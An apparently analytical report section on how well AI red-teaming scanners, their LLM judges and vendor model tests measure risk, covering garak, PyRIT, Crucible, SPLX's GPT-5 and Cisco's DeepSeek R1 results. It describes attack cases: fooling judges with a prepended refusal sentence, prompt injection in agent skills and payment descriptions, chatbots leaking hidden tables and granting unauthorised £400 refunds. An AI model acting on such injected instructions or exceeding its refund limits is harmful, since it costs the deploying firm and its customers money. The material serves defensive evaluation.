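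The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of the replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of the replies in six. In a report that breaks down results by category, the choice of judge could therefore determine which weaknesses look serious.

To find out which judge was right more often, the team had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the replies in those 22 categories. Garak's default judges matched its labels 72% of the time, and Grok matched them 89%. The first author then labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. This is a fairly limited human check, done by one person who had helped design the study. Grok and GPT-5.2 are also both large language models, so they may share biases that make them agree when both are wrong.

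Some categories showed very large differences that don't appear in the averages. On requests for malware, the default judge was right 21% of the time and Grok 95%. In a category called "Misleading", the default judge was right 2% of the time. It wasn't guessing, because the questions were yes-or-no and reversing its answers would have made it right 98% of the time. The rule and GPT-5.2 probably defined success in opposite ways.

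Fixed rules did better in four categories, including "Leak Replay", which tests whether a model repeats text from its training data. The default judge was right 88% of the time in that category, and Grok 79%. Erez and his co-authors therefore recommend replacing a scanner's judges selectively. In their test, replacing only the worst few raised accuracy from 72% to 82% and added 15 cents to a scan that cost about $15. Replacing all of them added $5.25. At these prices, cost is a poor reason for a vendor to keep a judge it knows is weak.

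The study provides less evidence on whether a repeat scan would give the same result. The team scanned each model three times at a temperature of 0 but pooled the runs, so the error bars on the disagreement rates show variation between models, not between runs.

### How well judges agree with people

*GuidedBench* (2025) reports more favourable results for language models as judges. It compared the labels of three language models with those of two experts, who each labelled 700 replies from a collection of 32,491. Each model agreed with each expert on between 88.5% and 97.1% of the replies. The experts agreed with each other about as often, on 93.4%.

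That seems to conflict with Gao's results, in which three chat models missed many of the real successes. The two studies used different replies and instructions, but they also measured different things. An agreement rate includes the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. If only 10% of the attacks in a scan succeed, a judge that misses half of the successes but gets the refusals right still agrees with people on 95% of the replies, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that figure.

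Gao also tried to fool the judges by adding harmless-sounding text around the harmful text, which he left unchanged. This changed at least 57% of each chat model's verdicts, and all of one model's. Much of the effect came from a single sentence of refusal at the start, which changed between 39% and 88% of the verdicts. PyRIT's judge had made a similar mistake when it scored an attack as failed because one half of the reply contained a refusal.

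A classifier trained for the task held up much better, changing its verdict in at most 6.7% of cases. But Gao reversed 21 of 30 confident and correct verdicts with an attack designed using the classifier's internal parameters.

This gives a seller of prompt hardening another way to improve a score by accident. Suppose the new system prompt tells the retailer's chatbot to begin any reply about refunds with "I'm sorry, I can't promise that". If the chatbot then promises the refund anyway, the judge may count the attack as a failure, which would lower the attack success rate without making the retailer any safer.

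Gao and Mu each tested judges from jailbreak research, not complete scanners. A vendor's judge may use a different model or have better instructions. The two Fujitsu studies tested the judges that come with scanners, but only in free tools.

A perfect judge would not make up for weak attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and co-authors reported that defences that had done well on fixed test sets mostly failed against attackers who adapted to them.

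### Scanners for AI agents

Scanners have more to look for in agents, because agents can act on what they read. Many agents load "skills", packages of instructions for particular tasks, and an attacker can hide a prompt injection in one. *SkillSecurer* (2026) compares three scanners that look for such injections, from Cisco, Nvidia and Tencent, with a tool by the paper's own authors.

The researchers planted the injections themselves, so they knew the right answer for every file. They ran each outside scanner with Claude Sonnet 5 as its language model, and also without one where the scanner allowed it. If a scan crashed, they counted the injection as missed.

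They also checked whether each warning was about the planted injection or something unrelated in the same file. Without this check, a scanner that called every file suspicious would appear to have found every injection. A buyer could test a product the same way, by planting a few flaws in a copy of its own system and checking whether the report describes them correctly.

These three scanners, however, do a narrower job than garak or PyRIT. They read a file before an agent uses it and do not attack the agent while it works, so a good result in this test would not show that a scanner could detect when someone talks an agent into sending a refund.

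### Automated attacks against human testers

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study that bears on whether a scanner or a team of human experts finds more. The researchers all worked for Dreadnode, a red-teaming company that sells automated testing and that CrowdStrike has since agreed to buy. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, Dreadnode's free site for practising attacks on AI systems.

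In most of Crucible's puzzles, the user has to get a model to reveal a hidden string of text, and the site checks the string to confirm that the attack worked. This avoids most of the trouble with judges. The researchers found that users who automated some of their attempts at a puzzle eventually solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for users who worked by hand. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 puzzles, though on several of them only one or two people had solved the puzzle that way.

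The users chose their own methods, so the gap may reflect differences between the users as much as between the methods. Someone who can write a program to attack a model probably knows more about the subject and is more determined than someone who types three messages and gives up, but both count equally in the comparison. The people working by hand were also visitors to a free site, and a professional tester might do much better.

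The number of tries differed even more. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual ones. Across the site, about 2% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance, 8 attempts would produce a success about 15% of the time, and 472 would almost always produce one. This is only a rough guide, because puzzles vary in difficulty and many users came back for further sessions. But it shows that making more attempts could account for the whole advantage, even if each automated attempt was no better than a manual one.

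The persistence of automated tools is still worth paying for. One puzzle gave a chatbot access to a database with a secret table called "concessions". An automated session failed 613 times. On the next try it asked for "confessions", and the chatbot said the request was not permitted, then listed the secret table's contents. Few people would have kept going that long. A judge that searched for words of refusal might have missed the success, but Crucible caught it by checking for the hidden string.

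People succeeded too. In another puzzle, a user asked the chatbot to write a riddle about its secret and send only the answer, so that the user could try to guess the riddle. This worked on the twelfth attempt.

More than half of the cases that Mulla and his co-authors counted as automated were hybrids, in which the user had also worked by hand. The success rate was 63.1% for these and 76.9% for pure automation. People may well switch methods when they are stuck on a hard puzzle, so the gap doesn't show that human help makes automation worse.

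The study also claims that successful manual attacks were 5.2 times faster, but its own median times, 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, give a ratio of nearly eight. As the study notes, few people bother to automate a puzzle they can solve in a few minutes, so the comparison is biased anyway.

### An agent that runs the whole test

A year later, Dreadnode's researchers cited these success rates as a reason to automate more of the work. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent that takes instructions in ordinary language, chooses and runs the attacks, and writes the report. The agent is part of the platform Dreadnode offers its customers.

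The agent attacked Llama Scout, a model from Meta, with 68 goals such as producing ransomware. It ran 674 attacks in about three hours without anyone writing code. The paper reports an attack success rate of 85%.

That figure, 573 findings divided by 674 attacks, does not match the platform's own labels. The platform classified only 401 attacks as jailbreaks and 20 as partial successes, 421 in total. The other 253 were refusals. If each finding stands for one attack, at least 152 of the "successes" were attacks that the model had refused. The paper also rates exactly 152 findings as low in severity. Counting only full jailbreaks, the success rate was 59.5%.

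Both figures come from the same scan, and a buyer who saw only the headline figure would think the model much weaker than the platform's labels suggest. A rate of 59.5% would still be alarming, and would have made the point without the higher figure.

The same model, Kimi K2, generated the attacks and judged the replies. Dheekonda and his colleagues acknowledge that automated judges can overestimate severity, and their platform lets people correct the labels. However, they give no figure for this judge's accuracy.

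The paper's title promises a reduction "from weeks to hours". The three hours come from this one test, which used only three kinds of attack, and the paper says a comprehensive assessment takes days. No human experts did the same task, so the test cannot show how much time the agent saves or what it missed that an expert would have found. The paper acknowledges that it does not formally compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's.

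Other papers on red teaming give human testers a larger role. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how the company's red team moved from fully manual testing to testing "supported by automation" with PyRIT. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should complement human judgement, partly because the field has no standard definition of success. It also warns that poorly done automation could give human testers fewer chances to develop their skills.

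The evidence supports buying automated tools for the number of attempts they can make. It does not show that a scanner can replace a skilled tester, because none of these studies compared a scanner with a professional team on the same system with the same time and budget.

### The missing tests of commercial products

None of the studies described here is an outside test of a closed commercial scanner. The Fujitsu teams tested free tools, and so did the researchers who compared scanners for agent skills. Dreadnode tested its own platform. Agent Security Index compared commercial platforms without testing them.

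Free tools are much easier to study because researchers can choose a version, read the judge's rules and publish everything another team needs to repeat the work. The comparison of skill scanners left out some tools because their implementations were unavailable. The vendor of a closed product can change the judge between two scans, and a customer who sees only the success rate could not tell.

Contracts may be another obstacle. Some makers of database software have long barred customers from publishing performance tests without permission. A buyer should check whether a scanner's licence has a similar clause, which could stop customers from warning each other about a poor judge.

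It is unclear how far the results for free tools apply to paid ones. A commercial product built the same way can fail in the same places, but its judge may be far better. A vendor that has measured its judge against human labels can settle the question by publishing the results and the labelled replies.

Brokman and his colleagues want regulators to set a minimum accuracy for judges in each category of attack. A scanner whose judge fell below the minimum in one category would not qualify to test for it, however many attacks of that kind the scanner contained. They also propose a shared platform where developers could submit their scanners for comparison. Fujitsu's own scanner would presumably have to meet the same standard.

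A buyer with the full log can do a smaller version of this without waiting for a regulator, by running a second judge over the same replies, as Erez and his co-authors did. If the product doesn't let buyers export the replies, they have to take its success rate on trust.

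## What organisations learn from a scan and from a continuing testing programme

How a buyer uses a scanner affects whether the attacks in a scan matter to the buyer and whether anyone fixes the flaws they expose.

A company can treat red teaming as a product by buying a scan, often before a release or an audit, and receiving a score. It can also treat red teaming as a process that its own staff run. They write a threat model, test the system against it, repair what they find, test again and monitor the system in use. They start over when the system or the attackers change, and they may use bought tools at any step.

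People have been uneasy about the product view for several years. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed AI industry cases and the research literature. They concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater", or measures that look protective but don't protect much. They also wrote a bank of questions to guide future exercises.

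### A bank chatbot that can issue refunds

Suppose a bank's chatbot can refund fees and disputed card payments. Its system prompt includes instructions to refund no more than £50 at a time and to pass larger claims to staff. To give a refund, the chatbot sends an instruction to the bank's payment software, which moves the money.

The bank buys a scan with a stock list of 1,000 attacks, most of which try to get the chatbot to write insults, hateful jokes or instructions for crimes. The judge counts 12 successes, so the report gives an attack success rate of 1.2%. The bank's staff read the 12 replies and tighten the system prompt. But the list included no requests for money, and the judge read only text, so it would not have detected a refund.

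The bank could instead start with the loss it wants to avoid, which is paying refunds it doesn't owe. Its staff would then ask who can trigger a refund. A logged-in customer can, and so can a thief who has the customer's phone. A dishonest shop might also be able to, because the chatbot reads the descriptions that shops attach to card payments, and one of these could contain a prompt injection.

To decide whether an attack succeeded, testers need to know who gave the instruction. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems that use language models, gives the example of an instruction to waive a required qualification, which is an attack if it comes from an ordinary evaluator but a valid exception if it comes from an administrator whose identity the system has checked. Similarly, a judge that sees only the words "Refund the full £400" can't tell whether they came from a manager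 or a customer pretending to be one.

The staff then ask how much someone could take. The £50 limit exists only in the system prompt, so the payment software would pay a larger refund if the chatbot requested one. Nothing limits the number of refunds either.

The testers open dummy accounts, tell the chatbot that a manager has approved a £400 refund, and check the balances. The money arrives in 3 of 20 tries. Engineers then put the limit into the payment software, which now rejects any refund above £50, and any that would take an account's total for the day above £100, unless a manager has logged in to approve it. The testers repeat the attack 200 times, and no account goes over the limit. The chatbot still sometimes announces a £400 refund that never arrives, a smaller problem that the bank has yet to solve. The fraud team sets up an alert for accounts that reach the limit several days in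 a row, and adds any new trick it discovers to the next round of tests.

| What the bank wants to know | After the stock scan | After one cycle of the process |
|---|---|---|
| Does the chatbot write offensive text? | Rarely, in reply to the 1,000 prompts on the list | Unknown |
| Can a customer get a large refund by lying? | Unknown | Yes, in 3 of 20 tries before the repair and none of 200 after it |
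| How much can one account take in a day? | Unknown | £100 without a manager's approval |
| Can a shop trigger a refund through a payment description? | Unknown | Unknown, but on the list for the next round |
| Who would notice a new trick? | Nobody in particular | The fraud team, if the trick sets off the alert |

It also matters where the fix is made. A better system prompt would only have made a bad refund less likely, and the bank would have needed many tests to measure by how much. The payment software enforces its limit whatever the chatbot writes, and an engineer can check that rule directly.

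The bank could have used a bought scanner for much of this, for example to make the £400 request hundreds of times. Someone at the bank would still have had to think of the goal, connect the scanner to dummy accounts and check the balances.

### Where the threat model comes from

Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, which draws on more than 80 operations up to October 2024, also recommends choosing the harms first and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause them. A model that helps with creative writing may also summarise patient records, where a mistake could do far more damage. Microsoft's red team plays ordinary users as well as attackers, because a system can fail people who mean no harm. At the bank, an honest customer who asks about a refund twice might receive it twice.

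In one of Microsoft's cases, the team found a weakness that a list of prompts would have missed. A service that used AI to process videos relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program, so an attacker could upload a specially made file and potentially reach internal systems. As with the refund limit, the developers made the repair outside the model, by updating FFmpeg and cutting it off from the network.

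At Microsoft, the red team finds weaknesses and the product teams repair them. The company put its Phi-3 models through several rounds of attack and repair. Its red team warns that a repair can create new risks, which is a good reason to test again. Microsoft's account of its own work includes five case studies but no repair rates. It explains the method well but provides little evidence that the method makes products safer.

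A buyer who doesn't write a threat model relies on the toolmaker's assumptions about who attacks and what counts as harm. CSET examined 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which can run tests on a target directly. Some, such as garak, are ready-made tests that are easy to run but hard to adapt. Others, such as Inspect, are frameworks that can test many kinds of system, but the buyer has to supply the test data and write some of the code. A company without programmers is therefore largely limited to the threats toolmakers anticipated.

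CSET gives the example of an AI office assistant with access to a company's email. A tool might test whether an outsider can trick the assistant into sending out confidential data. If the assistant passed, the company would still know little about whether the assistant might damage its computer systems while working for an honest employee.

Some of these assumptions come from the people who compile the lists of attacks. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who design, build or reuse such lists. The study found that the practitioners' ideas about risk led them to overlook who would use a system, where and how. Practitioners also differed by professional background, with some treating red teaming as exploration and others as classification. HarmBench, a well-known list, sorts its roughly 2,400 test cases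 under headings such as violence, hate and self-harm. No general list can cover how a particular bank handles refunds, so the bank's system could get a perfect score on HarmBench and still lose the bank money on refunds.

Better prompts would not reveal everything the bank needs to know. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a report by the research institute Data & Society and a partner organisation, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. They found that most exercises look for bad behaviour by sending prompts to a finished system. They consider this valuable but too narrow, because red teaming in other fields often exposes gaps in how an organisation works. At the bank, the people who wrote the system prompt may have assumed that the payment software had a limit, while the payments team assumed that the prompt was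 enough. Prompts would show that the limit didn't hold, but someone would have to talk to both teams to find out why, and whether they had misunderstood each other about anything else.

### Pressure on in-house testers

A company that runs its own tests avoids a seller's commercial interests, but its testers depend on an employer who may not welcome bad news. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, at technology companies, universities, outsourcing firms and government projects. Eleven described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing that began just before release. At that stage, a serious finding means expensive changes and a delay.

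One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win. Another tester's team got into a weather prediction system and paused its sensors. He said managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers.

Some in-house testing had become a checklist. An outside expert described receiving a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms, then writing prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat any of them. An engineer at an online shopping company said her firm would not be the least compliant on AI safety, but "we'll aim to be the second least", because regulators would then be unlikely to single it out.

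In-house testers can also be too familiar with a system. One participant said that testers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for flaws along the same lines and become less creative. Several participants both attacked systems and recommended repairs. If they later test those repairs, this creates a self-review threat inside the company.

Most of these testers did not use the kind of product that vendors sell. Of 15 red teamers asked, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on them, and their complaints included poor accuracy and a bad fit with their needs. The tools have changed since those interviews, the sample is small, and more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience. Ren and colleagues' interviews therefore can't show how common the pressure is, but they are reason enough not to assume that an in-house finding is free of the self-interest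 threat.

### How many organisations test more than once

More organisations now check their AI systems, but surveys disagree about how many. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of their AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier, though an assessment need not involve any attacks. Forty per cent assessed their tools periodically, 24% did so only once, and about a third had no process. The survey drew 804 responses from 92 countries, according to AB Magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*.

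Security companies' own surveys give widely varying figures for how much organisations test their AI systems. HackerOne, which sells testing by outside hackers, surveyed 303 security leaders in early 2026. It found that 94% of their organisations had added AI systems in the past year, but only 66% formally tested most of their AI systems (Stephens, *Some CISOs Feel Prepared for AI, Some Don’t*, on HackerOne's site). SandboxAQ, another security company, surveyed just over 100 security leaders in 2025 and found that 28% of organisations had done a full AI-specific assessment, according to BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025). In the same year, Cobalt, which sells penetration tests (attempts by hired experts to break into a customer's systems), reported that 95% of firms had run such tests on their generative AI applications.

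The wording explains part of the gap, since a full assessment is much more demanding than a single test. The percentages also don't show what the tests covered. A bank that had only scanned its chatbot for insults could truthfully report having tested it.

Vendors sell ongoing testing as well as tools. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, argues in an article by SecurityBrief UK that periodic testing assumed systems were stable, and that AI systems need continuous testing because they change with every update. She has a point about the updates, but her company makes money from continuous testing. A vendor could run the same stock list of tests every week and call that continuous testing, and the bank would still know nothing about its refunds.

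### Whether anyone repairs the findings

A company gains little from a finding it never acts on. The most detailed figures on repairs come from a vendor, Cobalt, and are based on tests of its own customers. Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* reports that customers had fixed 38% of the high-risk flaws its testers found in AI applications, the lowest share for any type of application. Cobalt rated 32% of its AI findings as high-risk, compared with 12% of findings overall.

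The Cyentia Institute, a research firm, analysed data for Cobalt from more than 16,500 tests over five years. According to its *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), the repair rate for high-risk AI findings had risen from 21% a year earlier.

Cobalt and Cyentia also report that the typical organisation resolves 86% of its high-risk findings. This isn't directly comparable with the 38%, which appears to be a share of all high-risk AI findings. A few customers with many unrepaired flaws could sharply lower that share without changing the result for the typical organisation. Cobalt's report from the previous year, *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, allows a closer comparison. Customers had resolved 69% of serious findings overall but only 21% of those in generative AI applications. Some of this difference may arise because AI findings are probably newer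 on average, so customers have had less time to resolve them.

Cobalt's marketing makes the problem sound slightly worse than its data suggest. Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) puts the ratio at two serious AI flaws left open for every one fixed. A repair rate of 38% gives a ratio of about 1.6 to one.

Cobalt's chief technology officer, Gunter Ollman, attributes the low repair rate largely to flaws in the models themselves, which a customer's security staff often can't fix. The bank would have this problem if it rented its model and had to wait for the developer to make the model harder to fool. But the bank could still limit what the model can do. Ollman similarly recommends blocking models' access to data. He also recommends continuous penetration testing, which Cobalt sells.

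Cyentia's analysis comes closest to comparing the product with the process. Organisations that tested as part of a continuing programme were 4.5 times as likely to resolve critical findings within three days as those that tested for compliance or from time to time. The result favours the process, but it covers all kinds of software, not just AI systems. Firms with continuing programmes probably also have more security staff, which would speed up repairs however they tested.

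Senior managers may not know whether their organisation makes repairs on time. In the survey that accompanied the test data, 57% of executives believed their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15% of the people doing the work agreed. A board that wants to know what happened after a scan should ask for the retest results. It should also ask whether "fixed" means that a tester tried the attack again and it failed, or only that someone marked the problem as closed.

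### What a bought scan does well

A continuing programme needs people who can write a threat model, and many firms don't employ any. Their realistic alternative to a bought scan may be no test at all. CSET accepts that a team with few resources may reasonably give up some human judgement for speed and scale, as long as it records what it gives up. The free tools can be very cheap to run. A commercial product costs more, but it can spare a small company from writing code.

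Scanners are especially useful for repeating tests after each change to the system prompt or the model. Stephens recommends automated tools for this regression testing, which checks that a change has not brought back an old problem.

He also explains how a company can build a scanner into a process. When an outside hacker reports a flaw, the company adds it to its automated tests, and when monitoring produces an alert, the red team turns it into a new scenario. The bank could add the £400 request to its stock list and run it after every update at almost no extra cost.

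A stock list can also catch what a threat model leaves out. The bank's staff thought carefully about refunds but never tested for insults, which the scan covered in an afternoon. Microsoft's red team leaves testing models on fixed sets of prompts to partner teams, and considers that work complementary to its own. Fixed sets make it easier to compare models, while red teaming can uncover harms that nobody has listed yet.

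### Whether any study measures learning

None of these interviews or surveys measures whether a continuing programme teaches an organisation more than a series of scans would. The interviews record what practitioners think, and the surveys mostly record what managers believe about their own companies. Cobalt's repair data show what customers did, but a company can fix a flaw quickly and make the same mistake in its next product.

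One Cyentia result suggests that learning may be limited. The organisations that fixed flaws fastest started with about the same share of high-risk findings as the slowest. If the fastest had learned to build safer systems, their share might have been lower. This is weak evidence, because they may have had fewer findings in total or more thorough testers.

HackerOne's survey is similarly hard to interpret. Organisations with more AI systems reported more attacks and higher costs, even though they used more testing methods. They also had more for attackers to target, so the survey doesn't show whether the extra testing helped.

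To measure learning more directly, researchers could give one group of companies a monthly scan and help another group run its own testing programme for the same cost. A year later, an outside team would attack the systems both groups had built since the start. If companies learned things from running a programme that they didn't learn from scans, the team should find fewer familiar mistakes in the programme group's new systems. A single company could make a rougher measurement from its own records by counting how many flaws in each round of testing repeat a mistake it had already fixed.

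## Cases in which the tester also sells fixes or models

Before the furniture retailer can test a chatbot, it has to choose an underlying model. Red-teaming companies publish tests of well-known models, sometimes within a day of release, and news sites repeat their verdicts. These free reports also advertise whatever else the companies sell. Reports by SPLX and Cisco contain enough figures for a reader to check whether the advice follows from the test.

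### SPLX's test of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and SPLX's *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025) came out the next day. SPLX, which now belongs to the security company Zscaler, sold automated red teaming, prompt hardening and guardrails. A bad result for GPT-5 could therefore help SPLX sell prompt hardening and guardrails.

SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against GPT-5 in each of three configurations: no system prompt, a basic prompt with generic safety instructions, and a prompt from SPLX's own hardening product. Higher scores are better.

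| System prompt | Overall | Security | Safety | Hallucination and trustworthiness | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 2.26 | 13.57 | Not given | 1.74 |
| Basic | 57 | 43.27 | 57.15 | 100 | 43.06 |
| Hardened by SPLX | 55 | 55.40 | 51.57 | 100 | 67.32 |

Security covers jailbreaks, prompt injection and access to sensitive data. Safety covers harmful content and misuse. Business alignment covers whether the chatbot refuses tasks outside its domain, avoids promoting competitors and avoids leaking information.

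SPLX claims that its hardening "brings GPT-5 to enterprise-grade safety levels", especially for business alignment and security. Those two scores were 24 and 12 points higher than with the basic prompt, but safety was almost 6 points lower and the overall score was 2 points lower. The hardened prompt scored far better overall than no system prompt, which scored 11, but the few generic instructions in the basic prompt had already raised that to 57. SPLX never defines "enterprise-grade". It also writes that the basic prompt "leaves significant gaps", so it is hard to see how a lower overall score could qualify.

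The overall score depends on weights that SPLX does not publish. A plain average of the four columns would be 61 for the basic prompt and 69 for the hardened one, so hardening would look like a clear success. If SPLX used a weighted average with the same weights in both rows, safety must account for at least about 70% of the total, perhaps because most of the scenarios were safety tests. A retailer that worries more about refunds than hate speech could reasonably weight the columns differently and prefer the hardened prompt.

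The fall in safety may also be partly chance. If the scores are pass rates and 250 of the scenarios tested safety, sampling error alone could produce a gap of about 9 points. With 750 safety scenarios, the gap could be about 5 points. Whether or not the fall is due to chance, nothing in the table suggests that hardening made GPT-5 safer than the basic prompt did. The problem is how SPLX described the results. There is little reason to suspect that it rigged the test, since it published the scores that undercut its claim.

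It's also unclear who wrote the basic prompt. SPLX calls it "a minimal, generic safety instruction layer" when describing its method, but "OpenAI's internal prompt layer" in its conclusions. A reader of the conclusions could easily think 57 is the best that OpenAI's own protection can do.

### Business alignment without a business

GPT-5 scored 1.74 for business alignment in the configuration with no system prompt. Without a system prompt, the model has no instructions that make a request for a poem off-topic, and no employer whose competitors it should avoid praising. As Derczynski and his colleagues argued about attacks in general, a tester needs to know what the builder intended before it can count a reply as a failure.

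SPLX's scores for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, support the same conclusion. GPT-4o scored 0.00 for business alignment with no system prompt and 98.82 with SPLX's hardened one. The score seems mainly to reflect whether a system prompt describes the model's job. A warning not to deploy a model without a system prompt is sound, but the retailer was unlikely to do that anyway.

The security scores are harder to explain. GPT-4o scored 81.95 with no system prompt but 52.37 with SPLX's basic one. Some tests may try to extract secrets from the system prompt, and a model without a system prompt would pass those automatically. But GPT-5 scored 2.26, also with no system prompt. A reader would need to see the replies to tell whether the models behaved so differently or the judge scored similar replies differently.

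SPLX concludes that runtime protection, "like SPLX's Guardrails", is indispensable, but it did not test GPT-5 with a guardrail. To support that conclusion, it would have needed to test a fourth configuration with the guardrail on and check that the guardrail let ordinary customer questions through. SPLX's results also suggest another remedy, since GPT-4o with a hardened prompt scored 97 overall. A buyer who trusted the scores could choose the older model and wait for evidence about the guardrail.

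The most useful part of the report is an example in which GPT-5 complied with a disguised harmful request. A buyer can try the same request on its own system, regardless of what SPLX sells.

### How the press reported it and how OpenAI replied

CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025) said that GPT-5 "completely fails on core security and safety metrics" and gave its security score as 2.4%, slightly above the 2.26 in SPLX's table. Ante Gojsalic, SPLX's chief technology officer, told CyberScoop that the scan results were "terrible". SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It's 'Nearly Unusable' for Enterprise* put SPLX's verdict in its headline and repeated the line about OpenAI's "internal prompt layer". Neither article mentions that SPLX sold prompt hardening and guardrails, although a caption in CyberScoop notes that the scores improve a lot with prompting.

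An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had tested GPT-5 with StrongReject, an academic benchmark for resistance to jailbreaks, and was continuing to improve its safeguards. CyberScoop also cited OpenAI's published account of its testing, which describes more than 9,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers and experts. Microsoft had said in a statement on the day of the release, before SPLX had published anything, that GPT-5 had one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model.

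Both companies also have a stake, because they sell access to GPT-5. Neither answer addresses SPLX's figures. The figure of nine thousand hours measures effort rather than results. A jailbreak benchmark covers only part of what SPLX tested, and doesn't show whether a furniture retailer's chatbot will stay on topic. Gojsalic explained the disagreement by saying that the two companies had probably relied on a narrow set of tests with little relevance to the industry, but he was guessing about tests he had not run. The retailer would learn more by testing GPT-5 with the system prompt it intends to use.

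### Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Cisco tested R1 within days, using researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and from Robust Intelligence, the red-teaming firm it had bought the previous year. They drew 50 harmful requests at random from the HarmBench list and used a program to search for a jailbreak for each. The program found one for every request, and people helped to verify the successes. The assessment cost less than $50.

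SecurityWeek reported that, among the other models, OpenAI's o1-preview had an attack success rate of 26% and the rest ranged from 36% to 96%. The model at 96% was a version of Meta's Llama. One reader commented under Cisco's post that Llama and GPT-4o had not done much better than R1.

With only 50 requests, some gaps could be due to chance, and 95% confidence intervals show which ones. For R1, the lower end of the interval is the success rate at which 50 successes in a row would happen 2.5% of the time. Solving p^50 = 0.025 gives p ≈ 0.929. The other two intervals use the same exact binomial method.

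| Model | Successful attacks | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 of 50 | 100% | 93% to 100% |
| Llama | 48 of 50 | 96% | 86% to 99.5% |
| o1-preview | 13 of 50 | 26% | 15% to 40% |

The intervals for R1 and Llama overlap almost completely. If the two models were equally easy to break, and the two failed attacks fell at random among the 100 results, both failures would land on Llama about a quarter of the time. Cisco's headline figure therefore doesn't show that R1 was worse than Llama. The gap between R1 and o1-preview, however, is far too large to be explained by chance.

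These intervals cover only the uncertainty from which requests were chosen. Cisco defines its rate as the percentage of requests for which it found a jailbreak, so a request counts as a success even if the program failed several times first. Cisco doesn't state how many attempts the program was allowed. The 100% means that a determined attacker could get R1 to help with any of the 50 requests, not that R1 would help anyone who simply asked.

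Cisco went further than its data when it suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". o1-preview, also a reasoning model, resisted attacks best of all the models tested. Another reader offered a simpler explanation, that DeepSeek had put little effort into safety. Researchers would have to compare versions of the same model trained with and without those methods to separate the two explanations.

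Cisco also wrote that its research reaffirmed the importance of "third-party guardrails". Cisco sells such a guardrail in AI Defense, the product whose testing method it had adapted for R1. As in SPLX's case, the researchers did not run the model behind a guardrail, so the test can't show how many of the 50 jailbreaks a guardrail would have stopped. The results would support choosing a model like o1-preview, which Cisco did not sell, at least as well as they would support adding a guardrail.

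### A government test of DeepSeek's models

Eight months later, a tester with no guardrail to sell evaluated the same family of models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models, including R1, with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, R1-0528 (a later version of R1), responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models.

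TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives slightly different ranges, 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the US models. It adds that CAISI ran the models from their weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, rather than through a developer's online service. This was certainly possible for DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download. Running them this way means that filters on DeepSeek's website did not affect the result.

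Unlike Cisco, CAISI also tested agents. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. CAISI ran these tests in a simulated environment, but for a company whose chatbot can move money, this weakness matters more than a harmful answer would.

CAISI also had a stake in the results. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, responded to its findings by saying "American AI dominates". Cisco and the US government could both gain from a bad result for DeepSeek, so their agreement is less independent than it looks. But their interests differed on American models. Cisco could sell guardrails for those too and would have gained from making o1-preview look weak, yet it reported a low attack success rate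 for that model.

A later report offers some reassurance that CAISI does not set out to condemn every Chinese model. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, and judged that it was probably the most capable model with downloadable weights at the time. It described the model's safeguards as mixed. GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models did, but seemed potentially more resistant to jailbreaks and agent hijacking than other downloadable Chinese models.

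Together, the two tests are good evidence that the R1 models were far easier to jailbreak than leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI used a different attack and a newer version of R1, and still found a very large gap. It did not test Llama, so its results don't show whether R1 was unusual among downloadable models. Its results also don't support Cisco's advice to buy a guardrail, because it didn't test one.

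### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

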